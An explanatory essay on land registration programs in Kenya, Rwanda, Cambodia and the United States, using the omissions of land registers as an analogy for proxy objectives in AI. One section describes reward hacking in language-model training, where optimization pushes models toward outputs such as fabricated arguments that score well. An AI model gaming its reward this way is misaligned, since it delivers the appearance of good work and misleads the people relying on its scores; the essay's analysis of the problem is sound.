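# What land registration programs teach about optimizing over state-legible representations

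## Land rights, land registers and proxy objectives

Land registration records rights to land in an official list, the *register*, which links each parcel to the rights in it and the people who hold them. A register normally refers to a *cadastre*, the official map and description of the parcels. Governments use the two together to collect taxes, settle disputes and show buyers and lenders whom to deal with. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a joint survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and its partners ILC and CIRAD, estimates that 35 percent of the world's land is formally documented. Much of the rest is under *customary tenure*, where rights rest on local rules and recognition rather than a state document. In sub-Saharan Africa, customary tenure covers 73 percent of the land, and states formally recognize it on 1 percent.

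*Formalization* enters existing land claims in a state record. Someone has to choose which claims to record, and officials, courts and banks then act on what the record contains. AI safety researchers study a similar situation, in which designers tell a system to maximize something measurable and the system acts without regard to whatever the measure leaves out.

### One field and its row

In an invented example, five parties use a 0.9-hectare field at the edge of a village where no land has been registered yet.

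| Who | What they may do | When | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household head | Chooses the main crop; may lend or let the field, but needs his kin's agreement to sell | All year | Inheritance from his father |
| His wife | Grows beans along one edge and keeps the proceeds; stays on if he dies | All year, for life | A marriage that the village recognizes and no office has registered |
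| His brother | Farms the north corner as his own | Every main season | Their father's spoken division |
| Tenant | Plants the lower half for a share of the harvest | This season and next | An agreement before witnesses |
| Herders | Graze cattle on the stubble and walk them through to the stream | Between harvest and the rains | Long practice |

The last four hold *secondary rights*, which are rights to use land that someone else is considered to hold. Such arrangements are common. *Legal empowerment of the poor through property rights reform* (Boone, 2017) describes African tenure systems in which a household opens its cropland to others for grazing after the harvest, and in which one relative may own the trees on land that the whole family controls. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, gives a more detailed example, an imaginary village based on practices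 he had encountered in Southeast Asia. When a storm fells a tree there, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours and the twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off.

Now a register arrives, and the field becomes this:

| Parcel | Area | Owner | Share | Restrictions on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 0.9 ha | The household head | Whole | None |

The register row omits the wife's beans and her expectation of staying on as a widow, the brother's corner, the tenant's two seasons, and the herders' grazing and their path to water. It also has no column for the time of year, so land that is one man's before the harvest and shared pasture afterwards is recorded as his all year.

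It also adds a right to sell. The head could not sell without his kin, but every buyer who reads "None" in the last column will conclude that he can. This is why Boone argues that titling almost always transforms and redistributes rights, even when its promoters say they are only recording existing ones.

The unwritten arrangement can still be unfair. Scott warns against romanticizing custom, which usually includes inequalities of gender, status and lineage. In his imaginary village, childless wives are not fed during a severe famine and are sent back to the places they came from. In the invented example of the field, the wife depends on her husband's family to honour her claim, which they might not do.

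### How a program makes the row

Programs differ in their order and vocabulary, but most involve the same steps, starting with an announcement. Under Kenya's *Land Adjudication Act* (1968), an official publishes a notice that defines the area and sets a period within which anyone with an interest in land there must claim it. People get at least seven clear days' warning before officials start marking boundaries. Rwanda, which set out to register every parcel in the country between 2009 and 2013, did much more to publicize its program. *Rwanda Land Tenure Regularisation Case Study* (Gillingham and Buckle, 2014) describes songs, plays, a telephone helpline and public meetings that just over 70 percent of people attended.

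The next step is *adjudication*, the decision about who holds what. In Rwanda, claimants brought identity cards, papers or witnesses, and staff recorded the landowner and other people with an interest in the plot. In Kenya, a committee of at least ten residents settles conflicting claims by customary law, and a decision needs three-quarters of the members voting.

*Demarcation* fixes the boundaries. In Rwanda, landowners pointed out their boundaries, preferably with the neighbours there to check, and staff drew them on aerial photographs. The whole process was cheap, at between £3.42 and £4.05 a parcel for 10.3 million parcels. Kenya's Act also lets the demarcation officer replace a curved or inconvenient boundary with a new one and adjust the neighbours' interests to suit, so the survey can change a field before it is registered.

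A period for objections follows. A Kenyan who disputes a committee's decision has fourteen days to complain. People can later object to the completed register, and Kenya's *Land Adjudication Regulations* (1970) allow sixty days after the ruling on an objection to appeal to the minister. Rwanda published its records and set aside time for mediation. The entry becomes final only after this period, and in some countries it legally ends the claims it omits.

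The last task, updating the register, never ends, because owners die, sell and divide their land. Errors also need correcting. Rwanda's government has promised that by 2027 it will resolve the demarcation problems left by its campaign. *What it will take to fix land demarcation issues*, in The New Times, notes that owners previously had to pay at least 25,000 francs for a correction. Some owners never registered their land, and according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2025), the current drive aims to register about 1.5 million parcels.

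The users of the invented field drop out of the record at these steps for different reasons. One reason is the *schema*, the set of entries a record has, which determines the kinds of right it can hold. Rwanda forbids the division of rural parcels smaller than one hectare, so the brother could at best become joint owner of a share in all 0.9 hectares, rather than sole owner of his corner. The wife drops out because of a rule about evidence. Rwandan staff entered husbands and wives together, and by 2012 men and women jointly owned 81 percent of the land, but nothing required staff to enter a partner who had no marriage certificate.

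A well-kept record could show the herders' grazing, because Kenya's form has a place for leases, rights of occupation and other interests short of ownership, but someone has to bring it up. If the claim period falls while the herders are elsewhere, the recording officer may, but need not, proceed as though they had claimed. The committee has a duty to mention unclaimed interests. Whether the herders are recorded then depends on whether its ten or so residents remember them and are willing to mention them, and some may prefer to keep the stubble for their own animals. A better schema would help the brother but not people who were absent when the clerk filled it in.

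Programs also differ in what the holder receives. A full *title*, enforced by courts and police, lets its holder sell or mortgage the land. A *certificate* is a cheaper record of a holding and often carries limits. Boone cites Tanzania's certificates of customary occupancy and an Ethiopian program that registered more than 20 million parcels to some 6 million households between 2005 and 2010 but barred them from selling. Demarcation alone establishes a parcel's boundaries without defining what its holder may do there.

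Programs also differ in who initiates registration. *Systematic* registration covers an area parcel by parcel, as in Rwanda. *On-demand* registration, which an FAO glossary calls sporadic, is usually prompted by an event such as a sale, so it favours people who have a reason to apply and the money to do it. Systematic registration reaches people who would never have applied, but also sets a deadline for neighbours who had seen no need to state their claims.

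### Scott on maps that make what they describe

Scott calls what the state gains *legibility*, meaning that officials at the centre can understand society through standard categories they can count. The villagers did not need a map, since everyone knew who held the meadow by the river, but the tax official and the land speculator did. The map's lack of detail was useful to them. It shows only parcel boundaries, so the same format works for a whole country.

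Scott describes a French deputy, Lalouette, who proposed under Napoleon to gather all local land practices, classify them and give them legal force. Practices varied from farm to farm and year to year, so any code would have been partly arbitrary, and local notables would have had their own preferences written into law. Centralizers opposed the proposal, which never passed, because it would have preserved the variety they wanted to remove.

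His strongest claim is that a cadastral map helps to create the tenure system it describes, because its categories have the force of law. In the invented field, the blank space inside the surveyor's boundary is at first only an omission. Then a bank lends against parcel 417, a court rejects the brother's claim because he has no entry in the register, and a buyer fences out the cattle. After some years the register's row is accurate, because the field really does have a single owner with no obligations.

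That outcome requires a state able to enforce its records, as Scott acknowledges. When Russian reformers tried to gather peasants' scattered strips into compact farms in the early twentieth century, some villages registered the consolidation on paper and went on farming the strips as before. Scott expects some unofficial system to survive beside every official one. His evidence, a set of historical cases and one composite village, shows how a register can remake land rights but not how often this happens.

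### The case for a register

Outsiders can ignore unwritten land rights. FAO's *Recording of tenure rights* argues that taking land from its legitimate holders becomes harder where reliable information on rights is easy to find. If a ministry offers a village's land to a plantation company, a household head listed in the register is better placed than one who is not. Registration may also encourage investment, since people improve land they expect to keep, and it lets governments tax land and plan around it. According to survey figures from FAO, ILC and CIRAD, about 1.1 billion adults think they are likely to lose some or all of their land or housing within five years. The same survey finds, however, that many people in sub-Saharan Africa feel secure without documents.

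In *The Mystery of Capital* (2001), the economist Hernando de Soto made the most ambitious case for formal property. He argues that the poor of developing and former communist countries already own substantial assets, which his institute estimated to be worth $9.3 trillion. He calls these assets "dead capital" because a house without a title gives shelter but cannot secure a loan. In his account, formal property has six effects. It records an asset's economic potential in writing, gathers scattered local records into one system, makes owners answerable for their debts, lets people compare and divide assets without touching them, connects owners with strangers, and protects transactions.

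De Soto's argument rests on giving distant lenders a way to learn who owns what, rather than on protection from seizure, since he observes that squatters and even mafias already guard their assets quite efficiently. He therefore praises the same reduction that worries Scott. In his view, a title is useful because it sets the physical house aside and keeps the qualities that matter economically. Much then depends on who decides which qualities those are. De Soto says a good record includes easements and leases, which would cover the herders' path and the tenant's seasons if anyone entered them. His $9.3 trillion figure is the value of what people hold, not the amount banks would lend against it.

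People support land registration for conflicting reasons. Boone observes that market reformers favour it because titled land can pass to whoever will use it most productively, while defenders of smallholders favour it because a recorded right helps farmers and herders stay where they are. A third group wants the register to name ethnic or indigenous communities as owners. For parcel 417, the first group would record no restriction on sale, the second would record a ban on sale, and the third would list the community as owner, which could leave a tenant from elsewhere with weaker standing than before. Some women's movements in Uganda, by contrast, have pressed for individual titles to escape the hold of custom. Boone argues that deciding to register land does not settle the prior question of who its legitimate holders are.

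### From the row to a proxy objective

In AI research, an *objective* is the quantity a designer tells a system to increase, and *optimization* is the search for actions that increase it. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they supply a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Anything people value that the proxy leaves out is an *omitted attribute*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a service that recommends content. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but the well-being of the community is extremely difficult to measure, so the objective includes revenue and omits well-being.

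*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Scott gives the example of France, which taxed houses by their number of doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917. The number was a reasonable proxy for a house's size, and assessors could count the openings without going inside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The state could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate, but the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

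*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in the training of language models. At first, a high score goes with good work. Harder optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the scorer was poorly prepared to judge, and for these a high score no longer indicates good work. The paper attributes the problem to compression. A scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. A land register also compresses, so a field that herders use and a field they don't use can have identical rows.

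Omission and gaming are different problems, however. The French householders knew about the tax and worked around it, whereas the herders can lose their grazing even when nobody is exploiting the register or wishes them harm. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on research on proxies to make the corresponding point that the gap between a proxy and its objective widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

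Suppose an agency uses software to allocate irrigation and loans across a district to raise the recorded output of registered parcels. For parcel 417, the software recommends a fence and a second crop straight after the harvest. Output rises and the owner repays the loan. The herders lose the stubble and the soil loses their animals' manure, but the register records neither loss, so the agency finds an improvement when it checks its results there. A local officer with the same plan would probably have heard from the herders before the fence went up, and might have left a gap in it. Software processing a hundred thousand rows gets no such input unless someone builds in a way to collect it.

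When a system acts on the rows of a land register at scale and its operators judge it by those rows, the effects may differ depending on how the register is used. A second crop leaves the cattle without stubble to graze, but a loan to repair the owner's roof takes nothing from them if he repays it.

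## How registration law ended customary rights

The law determines how much a gap in the register harms the people it leaves out. Three mechanisms are involved. *Omission* means the record has no entry for a right, or no field that could hold one. *Extinction* means a statute cancels any right the register does not show. *Alienation* means the named owner sells or mortgages land that he could not previously have disposed of alone. On parcel 417, the brother's missing entry does him no harm until extinction or alienation follows.

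Kenya offers unusually good evidence on these mechanisms because its 1963 land statute made registered ownership absolute, and its judges then disagreed for nearly fifty years about which customary rights survived.

### Consolidation and the Swynnerton Plan

Kenya's program began among the Kikuyu, in the crowded highlands of Central Province. *Registration of Title to Land in the Former Special Areas of Kenya* (Coldham, 1977) describes the tenure it replaced. A lineage, the *mbari*, held a ridge, and each of its families farmed a segment. Anyone who wanted to sell to an outsider had to offer the land to the lineage first and then get its head's consent. A family that ran short of land could settle an unoccupied ridge and found a new lineage. By the Second World War no unoccupied ridges remained, some families were farming dozens of tiny scattered plots, and lineage heads were losing control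 over sales. Many Kikuyu wanted individual titles as protection against the government, the settlers and one another.

In 1954 an agricultural official, Roger Swynnerton, proposed giving each African farmer a holding big enough to support a family, with an *indefeasible* title, meaning one that no rival claimant could defeat. He expected that farmers with secure titles would invest in their land and borrow against it. The Swynnerton Plan supplied the economic case for registration, but the colonial government was also fighting the Mau Mau uprising, whose fighters were mainly Kikuyu. After declaring a state of emergency in October 1952, it confiscated land from activists and suspected helpers and forced scattered households into villages. It also saw *consolidation*, the merging of each owner's plots into one, as a chance to reward loyalists with larger and better holdings. The first large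 scheme began in Nyeri district in 1953, a year before the plan and three years before any legislation covered the work.

A committee of elders decided who owned each plot. Staff measured the plots, added up each owner's holdings and gave him one block of the same total area, less a small percentage for public purposes. They did not try to record rights short of ownership, and the rules that legalized the work in 1956 did not provide for them. The register format had no place for such rights until an ordinance created one in 1959. A *muhoi*, a tenant by custom, often lost land that his family had farmed for years and got no compensation. In a *redeemable sale*, the seller could recover his land by repaying the price, but officials usually entered one of the two parties as owner, which ended the other's claim.

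Later registers had a field for interests short of ownership, but staff hardly used it. Coldham found no such entries in East Koguta, an area of Nyanza Province with 1,667 parcels. Officials saw finding the owner as their main task, and English legal categories gave them little help in recording anyone else's rights. If a man had died leaving a widow and a son, officials could enter the two as co-owners, split the land between them, or name either one as sole owner. Co-ownership and division both departed from custom, and naming one of them left the other's rights unprotected. The register was plainly incomplete, since ordinary households include wives, widows and sons with claims of their own, but it does not show how many of those people later had to leave.

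### What first registration did

By the middle of 1974 Kenyan officials had adjudicated about 8 million acres. The National Council for Law Reporting's *The Registered Land Act* (2010) is a revised edition of the statute that governed this land from 16 September 1963. Once the adjudication record was final, a registrar opened a register for each parcel. It had one part for the property, one for the owner and one for encumbrances, meaning burdens on the land such as leases and loans. The entry then had these effects:

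| Section | Rule | Effect on parcel 417 |
|---|---|---|
| 27(a) | The registered person becomes absolute owner | The household head owns all 0.9 hectares |
| 28 | The owner is free of all other claims, except those in the register, those listed in section 30 and any duties as a trustee | The brother must fit his claim into an exception |
| 30 | Some rights bind the owner without an entry, including existing rights of way and leases of up to two years | The herders may keep their path and the tenant his two seasons |
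| 11(3) | A recorded customary right of occupation becomes a tenancy from year to year | Even with an entry, the wife could face a year's notice |
| 126 | The register omits the details of trusts, and buyers may treat a trustee as full owner | A buyer need not ask whom the head holds the land for |
| 143(1) | Courts may not correct a first registration, even one that rests on fraud or mistake | The brother cannot have the entry changed |
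| 144(1)(b) | The state pays no compensation for mistakes in a first registration | Nor can he claim his loss from the government |

The rights that survived without an entry in the register were mostly those with an English equivalent, so on paper a tenant with a short lease was safer than the owner's brother. Section 30(g) also protected "the rights of a person in possession or actual occupation", which might have covered the owner's brother and wife, but lawyers disagreed about whether it included customary rights.

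Under Section 28, an empty encumbrances section had the same legal effect whether nobody else had a claim, nobody had asked about other claims, or the claimant was away.

The bar on correcting first registrations had a political origin. While committees were allocating land in Central Province, many Kikuyu were in detention or in the forests, and some returned to find their land registered to other people. The government feared that reopening those entries would undo years of work and revive wartime hatreds. In one early case, a committee allocated a plot to Ethan Njau, then reversed itself and gave it to someone else. In 1960 the appeal judges agreed that the committee had exceeded its powers, but they refused to order a correction because the register had passed to a different official and the 1959 ordinance forbade interference with a first registration. Njau could still claim compensation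 under that ordinance. The 1963 Act removed this remedy for first registrations, and the government did not adopt an official mission's later proposal to let the High Court authorize reviews.

### Extinction and rescue in the courts

In *Obiero v Opiyo* (1972), a widow with a registered title sued the sons of her co-wives for trespass. They said they had cultivated the land since time immemorial. Bennett J of the High Court ruled for the widow. He was not satisfied that the sons had ever held customary rights there, and added that registration would have extinguished such rights anyway, because section 28 freed the owner from other claims and section 30 did not list customary rights among the exceptions. Coldham notes that this second point was *obiter*, a remark the decision did not depend on.

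A year later, in *Esiroyo v Esiroyo*, another judge, Kneller J, applied the remark to people who did have customary rights. A father was the registered owner of 22 acres, and two of his sons had long farmed about ten of them. He had gone to prison for damaging their crops and possessions, and he now sued them for trespass. Kneller J accepted that the sons had rights of occupation under customary law, but he held that registration had extinguished those rights and found for the father. The sons' families lost their homes and livelihoods, and the sons owed 4,000 shillings in damages plus costs.

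In *Kiebia v M’lintari & another* (2018), the Supreme Court of Kenya later named this rule the Bennett doctrine and traced it through decades of cases. In one of them, the High Court case *Joseph Karisa Mutsonga vs Johnson Nyati* (1984), the parties disagreed about whether one had given the other land outright or only as security for a loan. The registered owner argued that first registration had ended any right the other man had. The High Court restated Bennett J's rule, and the Court of Appeal did so again in 1997.

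Whether Bennett J misread the Act is less clear than the Supreme Court suggested. The 1959 ordinance had expressly protected unrecorded rights of occupation under "native law and custom". The drafters of the 1963 Act dropped that clause and provided instead that recorded rights of occupation would become yearly tenancies. Coldham infers that they meant unrecorded rights to end. But in a 1969 handbook, three years before *Obiero*, the Chief Land Registrar advised staff that section 30(g) protected people living on land by customary right, such as widows and customary tenants.

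Judges could also get around the rule by using a *trust*, which obliges the legal owner of property to hold it for someone else's benefit. Section 28 left an owner's duties as a trustee in place. In a case filed at Nyeri in 1972, a man had inherited land from his father under Kikuyu custom, but while he was in detention his uncle was registered as its owner. The uncle later told him to leave. Bennett J, the judge in *Obiero*, declared that the uncle held the whole plot on trust for his nephew. The Chief Land Registrar had recommended the same device to a magistrate in 1971. He wrote that he could not alter a first registration, but that the court could declare the owner a trustee and order him to transfer the land, an "indirect method" that "achieves the same results."

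The result could thus depend on how a claimant framed the case. Coldham thinks the Esiroyo sons would probably have won if they had claimed to own their ten acres under a trust, rather than only a right to stay there. In *Kanyi Muthiora v Maritha Nyokabi Muthiora* (1984), a registered owner appealed to Kenya's Court of Appeal against an order to transfer three acres, relying on first registration. Chesoni J held that registration had not extinguished the claimant's rights under Kikuyu law or relieved the owner of her duties as a trustee. Even Kneller J, who by then sat on the appeal bench, accepted that the claimant's occupation gave her rights against the owner. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that trusts could arise from customary claims, although it had endorsed the opposite doctrine in 1997.

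These rulings show what the law allowed owners to do, but not how often they did it. Law reports omit families who settled privately and widows who left without suing. Local court files give slightly better evidence. At the magistrate's court in Muranga, Coldham counted 6 disputes over first registration in 1969 and 24 in 1973. The rise is clear, but the numbers are small, and registration in the district had been unusually hasty. He also found that boundary disputes, which had caused bitter and sometimes bloody feuds, had almost disappeared. People he interviewed usually named this as the program's main benefit. The new disputes were between close relatives over who owned land inside the agreed boundaries.

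### Customary trusts after 2012

Parliament replaced the 1963 Act in 2012. Kenya Law's *Land Registration Act* keeps absolute ownership, now in section 24, but section 28(b) makes "trusts including customary trusts" binding on registered land even if they are not entered in the register. Section 26 lets people challenge a title, including a first registration, that its holder obtained by fraud or that someone acquired illegally or through a corrupt scheme. The 2012 Act originally listed a spouse's rights over matrimonial property among the rights that bind without an entry, but Parliament deleted that item in 2016. The list no longer includes short leases either, although it still covers rights that other statutes create.

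In *Kiebia*, the Supreme Court considered the older cases. In 1963, a clan in Meru agreed to divide its land and register each portion in the name of one member, who would hold it for a whole household. Two of three brothers became the registered owners of their household's two parcels. The third brother's children sued for a share in 1995. They could prove that they had lived on one parcel but not the other, so the court had to decide whether a customary trust requires occupation.

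Kenya's Supreme Court held in 2018 that registration does not by itself extinguish customary rights. The outcome depends on the nature of the holding and the intention behind the registration. The judges also declared that the rights of occupiers under the old section 30(g) were customary rights, which reversed *Obiero* and *Esiroyo*. Their main argument was constitutional. Kenya's former constitution extinguished customary rights in trust land, the land that county councils held for its residents, only when a council set the land apart for a public purpose, and it required prompt and full compensation. In their view, Bennett J and Kneller J had wrongly treated ordinary registration as extinguishing these rights too. They also reasoned that customary rights were too fluid and complex for a register to express in full, so the law had to recognize the rest in some other way.

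The ruling does not affect cases that courts had already decided, and the judges warned that not every claim to land will amount to a customary trust. Their criteria include that the land belonged to a family, clan or group before registration, that the claimant belongs to that group and is not too remotely related, and that the registered owner is also a member. The last criterion fits a dispute between cousins better than a claim against an outsider who has bought the land.

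Coldham argued in 1977 that customary rights of occupation should not survive registration, because buyers could not discover exactly what they were and the land would become unsaleable. He wanted courts to use trusts in the hard cases, and to be able to correct first registrations that rested on fraud or mistake. The 2012 Act protects more people than he proposed, but it makes the register a less complete guide for strangers, whom de Soto most wanted it to serve. In *Muutu & another v Muutu & another* (2024), a Kenyan magistrate wrote that the law was now settled, but parties still dispute how it applies. In *Roche v Roche & another* (2025), before Kenya's Court of Appeal, one party cited *Kiebia* to argue that a judge had presumed a trust without evidence that anyone intended one.

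### Allotment in the United States

From 1959, Kenya partly restrained sales of registered land in the former African reserves by requiring the consent of a local control board. The United States had weaker restraints, and individual title there helped move vast amounts of land out of Native American ownership. The General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations that tribes had held in common. Each head of a family received up to 160 acres and each single adult 80, while a wife received nothing in her own name until Congress amended the Act in 1891. The government held each allotment in trust for twenty-five years, during which the holder could not sell it, and then issued full title. The government could also buy the remaining "surplus" land from the tribe and open it to settlers.

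In 1934 John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, told Congress that Indian landholdings had shrunk from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. About 60 million acres of the loss was land that tribes ceded or the government opened as surplus. Individuals lost roughly 27 million more acres that had been allotted to them, largely through sales and unpaid taxes after they received full title. Congress had sped up these losses in 1906 by letting officials issue full titles early to people they judged competent. It ended allotment in 1934.

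Sales and other transfers by named owners therefore account for a little under a third of the loss. Most of the rest was lost because the government treated land as spare if no individual held it, even though a tribe might use it for grazing or hunting. That resembles omission, since the allotment rolls listed individuals and had no way to record a common right. But Congress wanted land for settlers, and the United States had already confined the tribes to reservations by war and treaty. Officials could work out from the rolls how much land was left over, but taking it was a political decision.

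### Conquest, policy and scarcity

Much of Africa's customary land was lost without any land registration. Alden Wily (2006), in *Land Rights Reform and Governance in Africa*, traces most of the continent's tenure insecurity to colonial and later governments that refused to treat customary holdings as property. They classed pastures and woodlands as unowned, then turned them into reserves or leased them to companies, often without compensation. She estimates that communities in sub-Saharan Africa lost several hundred million hectares this way. By comparison, Kenya had adjudicated a little over 3 million hectares by 1974. Alden Wily also argues that titling programs widely extinguished secondary and common rights. But an enforceable register entry would have given a community a defence against a ministry that claimed its forest.

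Another explanation for the loss of customary rights is land scarcity. Economists have long argued that as population and markets grow, rights to land become more individual and holders begin to demand formal titles. In *The Evolutionary Theory of Land Rights as Applied to Sub-Saharan Africa* (1996), the economist Jean-Philippe Platteau accepted that rights were becoming more individual but doubted that states needed to respond by issuing titles. Farmers could often get most of the expected benefits from informal local arrangements, while titling was expensive and could make people with weaker claims less secure. If rights were already narrowing, critics cannot blame registration for every claim that disappeared afterward, and supporters cannot credit it with all the investment that followed.

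The Kikuyu evidence supports him up to a point. Lineage heads were losing control over sales before anyone issued a title, and customary tenants were already insecure. In 1958 a government working party concluded that Africans' rights had in many cases become "something like full ownership" and should be recorded as that. Coldham objects that clan elders still had considerable power over land even among the Kikuyu, and that most family members still held customary rights in the family's land. Section 27 turned something like full ownership into absolute ownership, and section 143 stopped the courts from correcting the result. When the officials arrived, custom still gave sons a plot and widows a place to live. Scarcity may have weakened those rights, but the Esiroyo sons lost theirs because a judge held that registration had ended them.

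## What fieldwork found: elite capture and registers that went out of date

Researchers who interviewed villagers, and a few official inquiries, found some of the people who had lost land without going to court. They also found people who had gained from registration, often through *elite capture*. In elite capture, better-placed people use their position, money or knowledge, often within the rules, to take a program's benefits or to record others' land as their own.

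### Who gains at each step

Cambodia's first attempt at mass titling favoured people who knew early what land would be worth. In 1989 its communist government invited every household to apply for title to the land it held. *Cambodia's land management and administration project* (Biddulph 2014) cites unverified official estimates of 3.7 to 4 million applications. Applicants got a receipt, and at most about one in ten later got a title. Foreign money was arriving at the same time, and the state used much of its limited capacity to issue titles to high-ranking officials, who were making deals with investors.

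The next opportunity for elite capture is the committee that decides who owns what. Coldham studied one in East Koguta, in western Kenya. Its thirty-three members were unpaid and all men, and many ran prosperous farms. He suspected that some had stood for election hoping to enrich themselves. But the records were incomplete and local feelings about the committee were so strong that he thought an objective assessment was nearly impossible.

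Coldham had clearer evidence of capture within families. When a Kikuyu man died, his eldest son or brother became *muramati*, the guardian who looked after the family and shared out the land. Citing earlier research, Coldham reports that some guardians registered themselves as owners of the dead man's land and then cheated their relatives. A committee that wanted one owner for each plot would have had little reason to question the man who already spoke for the family.

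The expense and difficulty of getting documents matter most after the first registration. In the early 1970s, Kenyan heirs who wanted inherited land in their own names needed a death certificate, which only an office in Nairobi issued. They then had to go to a magistrate's court and, if they wanted to divide the plot, a land control board. They paid fees at every stage. Haugerud and Mwangi (2024), in *Time and title deeds in post-reform agrarian Kenya*, describe a similar barrier in Embu County, where one of them began fieldwork in 1979. Women there often lack the money, legal knowledge and connections to take a land dispute to court, which leaves the decision with male relatives.

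An objection period helps only people who can tell from the draft record that they are about to lose something. In January 2007, families living around a lake in Phnom Penh had thirty days to inspect a map of their area. It showed none of their plots and listed the owners as "unknown".

Land also changes hands later, when owners need money. The Kikuyu redeemable sale, which lets the seller buy the land back, limited the damage. Coldham found owners still using it, often in secret, to raise a few hundred shillings for school fees or a bus fare. After an outright sale, the seller has no right to buy the land back. Haugerud and Mwangi describe how a patriarch in financial distress may sell family land bit by bit, until none is left for the sons and daughters who expected to inherit it. Such sales do not follow every program. *Pilot Land Tenure Registration in Rwanda* found frequent transfers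 after registration but rejected the hypothesis that they were distress sales.

Elites could gain more from public land. By the 1970s Kenyan politicians were selling and handing out land documents, some of them fake, to raise campaign money and reward supporters. A government commission chaired by the lawyer Paul Ndung'u investigated the illegal allocation of public land and reported in 2004. An official could turn public land into private property by issuing a deed, so these documents created private rights as well as omitting existing ones.

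### Boeung Kak

Cambodia tried again in 2002, with support from the World Bank, Finland and Germany. Under a new law, people who had occupied land peacefully for five years could become its owners. Surveyors and village volunteers mapped every plot in a village and displayed the map for thirty days. Officials then issued titles for the plots that nobody contested. Disputed plots went through a separate process so they would not delay the rest. A title cost about $11 to produce, low by international standards, and farmers paid about $2.50 per hectare for it.

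The program failed around Boeung Kak, a lake in the centre of Phnom Penh. About 4,250 families lived there. People had settled the shore after the fall of the Khmer Rouge in 1979, and by 1991 they had occupied most of it. Many said they had papers signed by local chiefs, or family books and utility bills that proved how long they had been there. In 2009 a housing rights group complained on their behalf to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank has followed its own policies. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Cambodia* (2010) sets out what happened:

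| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | The government agrees in principle that a private company, Shukaku, may develop the site |
| March 2006 | The city announces that officials will adjudicate land claims in the whole commune, including the lake |
| January to February 2007 | The map goes on display with village boundaries, no individual plots and owners "unknown" |
| February 2007 | Four days after the display ends, the city leases 133 hectares to Shukaku for 99 years for $79 million |
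| August 2008 | The government changes the legal category of the land, and the company starts filling the lake with sand |
| April 2009 | The city issues a final eviction notice |
| September 2009 | The government cancels the rest of the Bank's loan, after the Bank asks it to stop the evictions |

In June 2008, project staff told the Bank that the area was "state public land", which nobody can come to own by living on it. That August, the government reclassified it as "state private land", which can pass into private hands. This undermined the official reason for leaving the families out. The Panel reasoned that once the government had decided the land no longer served a public purpose, residents could reasonably expect officials to consider their claims too.

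The city offered the families three choices. They could take $8,500, or take $500 and a home more than twenty kilometres outside the city, or spend four years at a site equally far out while the developer built them housing at the lake. Many who moved earned less because they were so far from the city, and some sold their new homes and came back.

The Panel concluded that the residents had been denied due process and that the evictions had done them "grave harm". It blamed the Bank for an ambiguous project design and for not acting when it first learned of the problem. According to the Phnom Penh Post, Cambodia's land ministry rejected the finding that the project had unjustly excluded the residents. The other donors also maintained that the lake was outside the project because the land was in dispute.

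Estimates of how many people were evicted vary by date and source. The Panel cited estimates of more than 1,500 families and said nobody knew the exact number. Later, the Cambodia Daily's *World Bank's Boeng Kak Failure Cited in UN Report* gave a figure of more than 3,000 families, and the Bretton Woods Project's *Cambodia and the limits of World Bank accountability* (2011) gave one of about 20,000 people. A review by the Bank's staff found that at least 2,600 more families in other project areas had lost their homes or might lose them. The Bank suspended new loans to Cambodia until the government and the lake families agreed on compensation.

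The titling project probably did not cause the evictions. The company had its agreement seven months before titling began, and the authorities had been evicting people in Phnom Penh for years before the project existed. The project's role was to promise residents a hearing and then produce an official map that omitted them. Boeung Kak is therefore weak evidence against registration itself. The families wanted titles, which might have given them some defence.

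### Titles where land was already safe

Under its founding document, the project would not title land where disputes were likely "until agreements are reached on the status of the land". Officials were thus meant to settle disputes before issuing titles. The Panel found that staff, donors and government had come to treat this rule as a reason to avoid such places altogether. The project's target of one million titles reinforced this reading, and some of the people the Panel met called the approach "going for the low-hanging fruits".

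The project was also supposed to map state land. About 80 percent of Cambodia was under state control, with no established boundary between the land the government could dispose of and the land it could not. The mapping made little progress, and in January 2009 managers proposed to cancel most of what remained. Without these maps, a city could leave any area out of titling and treat it as state land by default.

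Biddulph argues that the same thing happened across the countryside. Surveyors worked in long-settled rice villages where people already felt secure. They avoided the former forests and battlefields of the north-west, where most of the land conflicts were. In the rice village he studied closely, people did not fear losing their land before or after titling. They were very pleased with their titles, but they farmed as before and borrowed on the same terms. When he asked officials at every level, from the commune to the national government, for one case in which a title had changed how someone farmed, none could name one.

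His explanation is that Cambodia's rulers relied on being free to hand out forest and valuable urban land, but gave up little by titling rice farmers' land and won some goodwill by doing so. He suggests that when donors offer rights a government does not want to enforce, the government accepts the project and steers it to places where those rights make no difference. He calls this a "geography of evasion". He leaves open whether the donors' staff failed to notice, chose the easier option or felt powerless to object.

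A single village could not establish a national pattern, but the World Bank's own maps support him. *The formalization fix?* (Dwyer 2015) compares two of them. The 2009 map marked whole provinces, about 60 percent of the country, as the project's target area. The 2011 map marked only the communes where systematic titling had taken place, a small fraction of that area. The project's managers, defending themselves against blame for land conflicts, said that most had happened elsewhere. Dwyer points out that this defence confirms the critics' complaint.

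The number of titles had become a proxy objective for security of tenure. It rose each time surveyors finished an easy village and did not fall when they skipped a difficult one. Even if every title counted was accurate, the total gave no information about the places where people were losing land. The invented parcel 417 had a different problem, since its row had no columns for the herders or the brother. Adding columns would not have helped people in a commune that the surveyors never visited.

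Some households lost out even where the surveyors went. An independent review in 2006 visited thirteen areas and found that titling had harmed 19.6 percent of households, usually because officials refused to register land that those households held or used. The project had no system for monitoring its effects, so its managers had very few figures on security of tenure, despite having plenty on titles.

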